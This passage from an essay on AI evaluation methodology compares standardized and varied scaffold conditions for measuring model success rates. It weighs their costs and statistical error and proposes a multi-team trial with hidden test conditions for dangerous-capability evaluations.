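These figures leave out the work of building and debugging several scaffolds, which may cost more than the runs. Using existing scaffolds can reduce that work. *When Agents Fail* (2026) combines three models with four publicly available scaffolds on six benchmarks and repeats everything four times, for 35,472 planned attempts. This many attempts is affordable with inexpensive models, but at $204 each they would cost more than $7 million.

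Critics may also say that scores from varied conditions are no longer comparable with earlier scores. This is true if the evaluator draws new conditions for every model, but the evaluator can reuse the same eight. If an older model and its successor both run under those eight, the comparison can be distorted only if some conditions favor one model over the other, and averaging across conditions reduces that distortion.

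Suppose this interaction has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as in Messing's estimate for Terminal-Bench, and each of the two models gets 400 runs. The error of the difference between them is about 6.0 points with one shared condition and 3.9 with eight. Using several shared conditions therefore improves the comparison if someone reruns the older model under them. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a core test under the old conditions.

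### The missing experiment

All these calculations depend on an assumed spread between conditions. A direct trial would show whether varied evaluations predict new results better than standardized ones when both cost the same.

Bai and colleagues have run a similar trial for training. They trained two open models, each with two algorithms, to carry out office and computer tasks. They used either one scaffold or 18 varied combinations for training, and tested the models on 18 other combinations. Varied training raised the average success rate by 3.6 to 9.8 points. The models with varied training also did better in all 12 comparisons in Claude Code, which neither version had used in training. Those gains ranged from 0.1 to 10.5 points. The results show that models can learn habits specific to one scaffold. They don't show that a varied test gives better predictions, because a fixed model doesn't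 learn from the conditions in which an evaluator tests it.

For evaluation, several independent teams would test the same model on the same hacking tasks. Each team would produce two results:

- a standardized result from 400 runs under the one condition that the team considers best suited to the test
- a varied result from 400 runs, including the pilot and the retest

Before starting, each team would publish its plan and agree to count engineering time as part of the cost. It would use each version to predict the model's average success rate in unseen conditions, with a 95 percent interval, and the model's highest success rate there.

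A separate group would build perhaps 20 other conditions and keep them secret until the teams had submitted their predictions. As in Bai's trial, some should combine familiar settings in new ways, and others should use scaffolds from outside the teams' lists. The organizers would compare how large the prediction errors were, how often the intervals contained the result, and how often a team would have cleared a model that exceeded the threshold in a hidden condition.

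The trial should also include a third version in which each team spends the same amount searching for the strongest single set-up. Careful evaluators already look for dangerous capabilities this way, and it may find the highest success rate more reliably than a balanced set of conditions. The varied version could then be better at measuring the average success rate but worse at finding the highest, which matters more for safeguards.

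The number of teams matters more than the number of runs. With the example's spread of 12 points, a study with six teams would have roughly a two in three chance of detecting that the varied version predicts the average better, and a study with 12 teams would have about a nine in ten chance. With a spread of 3.5 points, even a study with 12 teams would miss the difference more than half the time. For 12 teams, the standardized and varied versions together need 9,600 runs, which would cost at most $28,800 at $3 each. The third version and the hidden conditions would cost extra.

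Researchers could rehearse the analysis with existing data. *Harness-Bench* (2026) has results for ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. An analyst could set aside four of the scaffolds and predict a model's average with them, first from its results with one of the remaining three, then from its results with all three, using the same total number of runs. But as with the regrouped mouse data of 2009, all the results come from a single project, so the rehearsal could not show how well either version predicts what an independent team would find.
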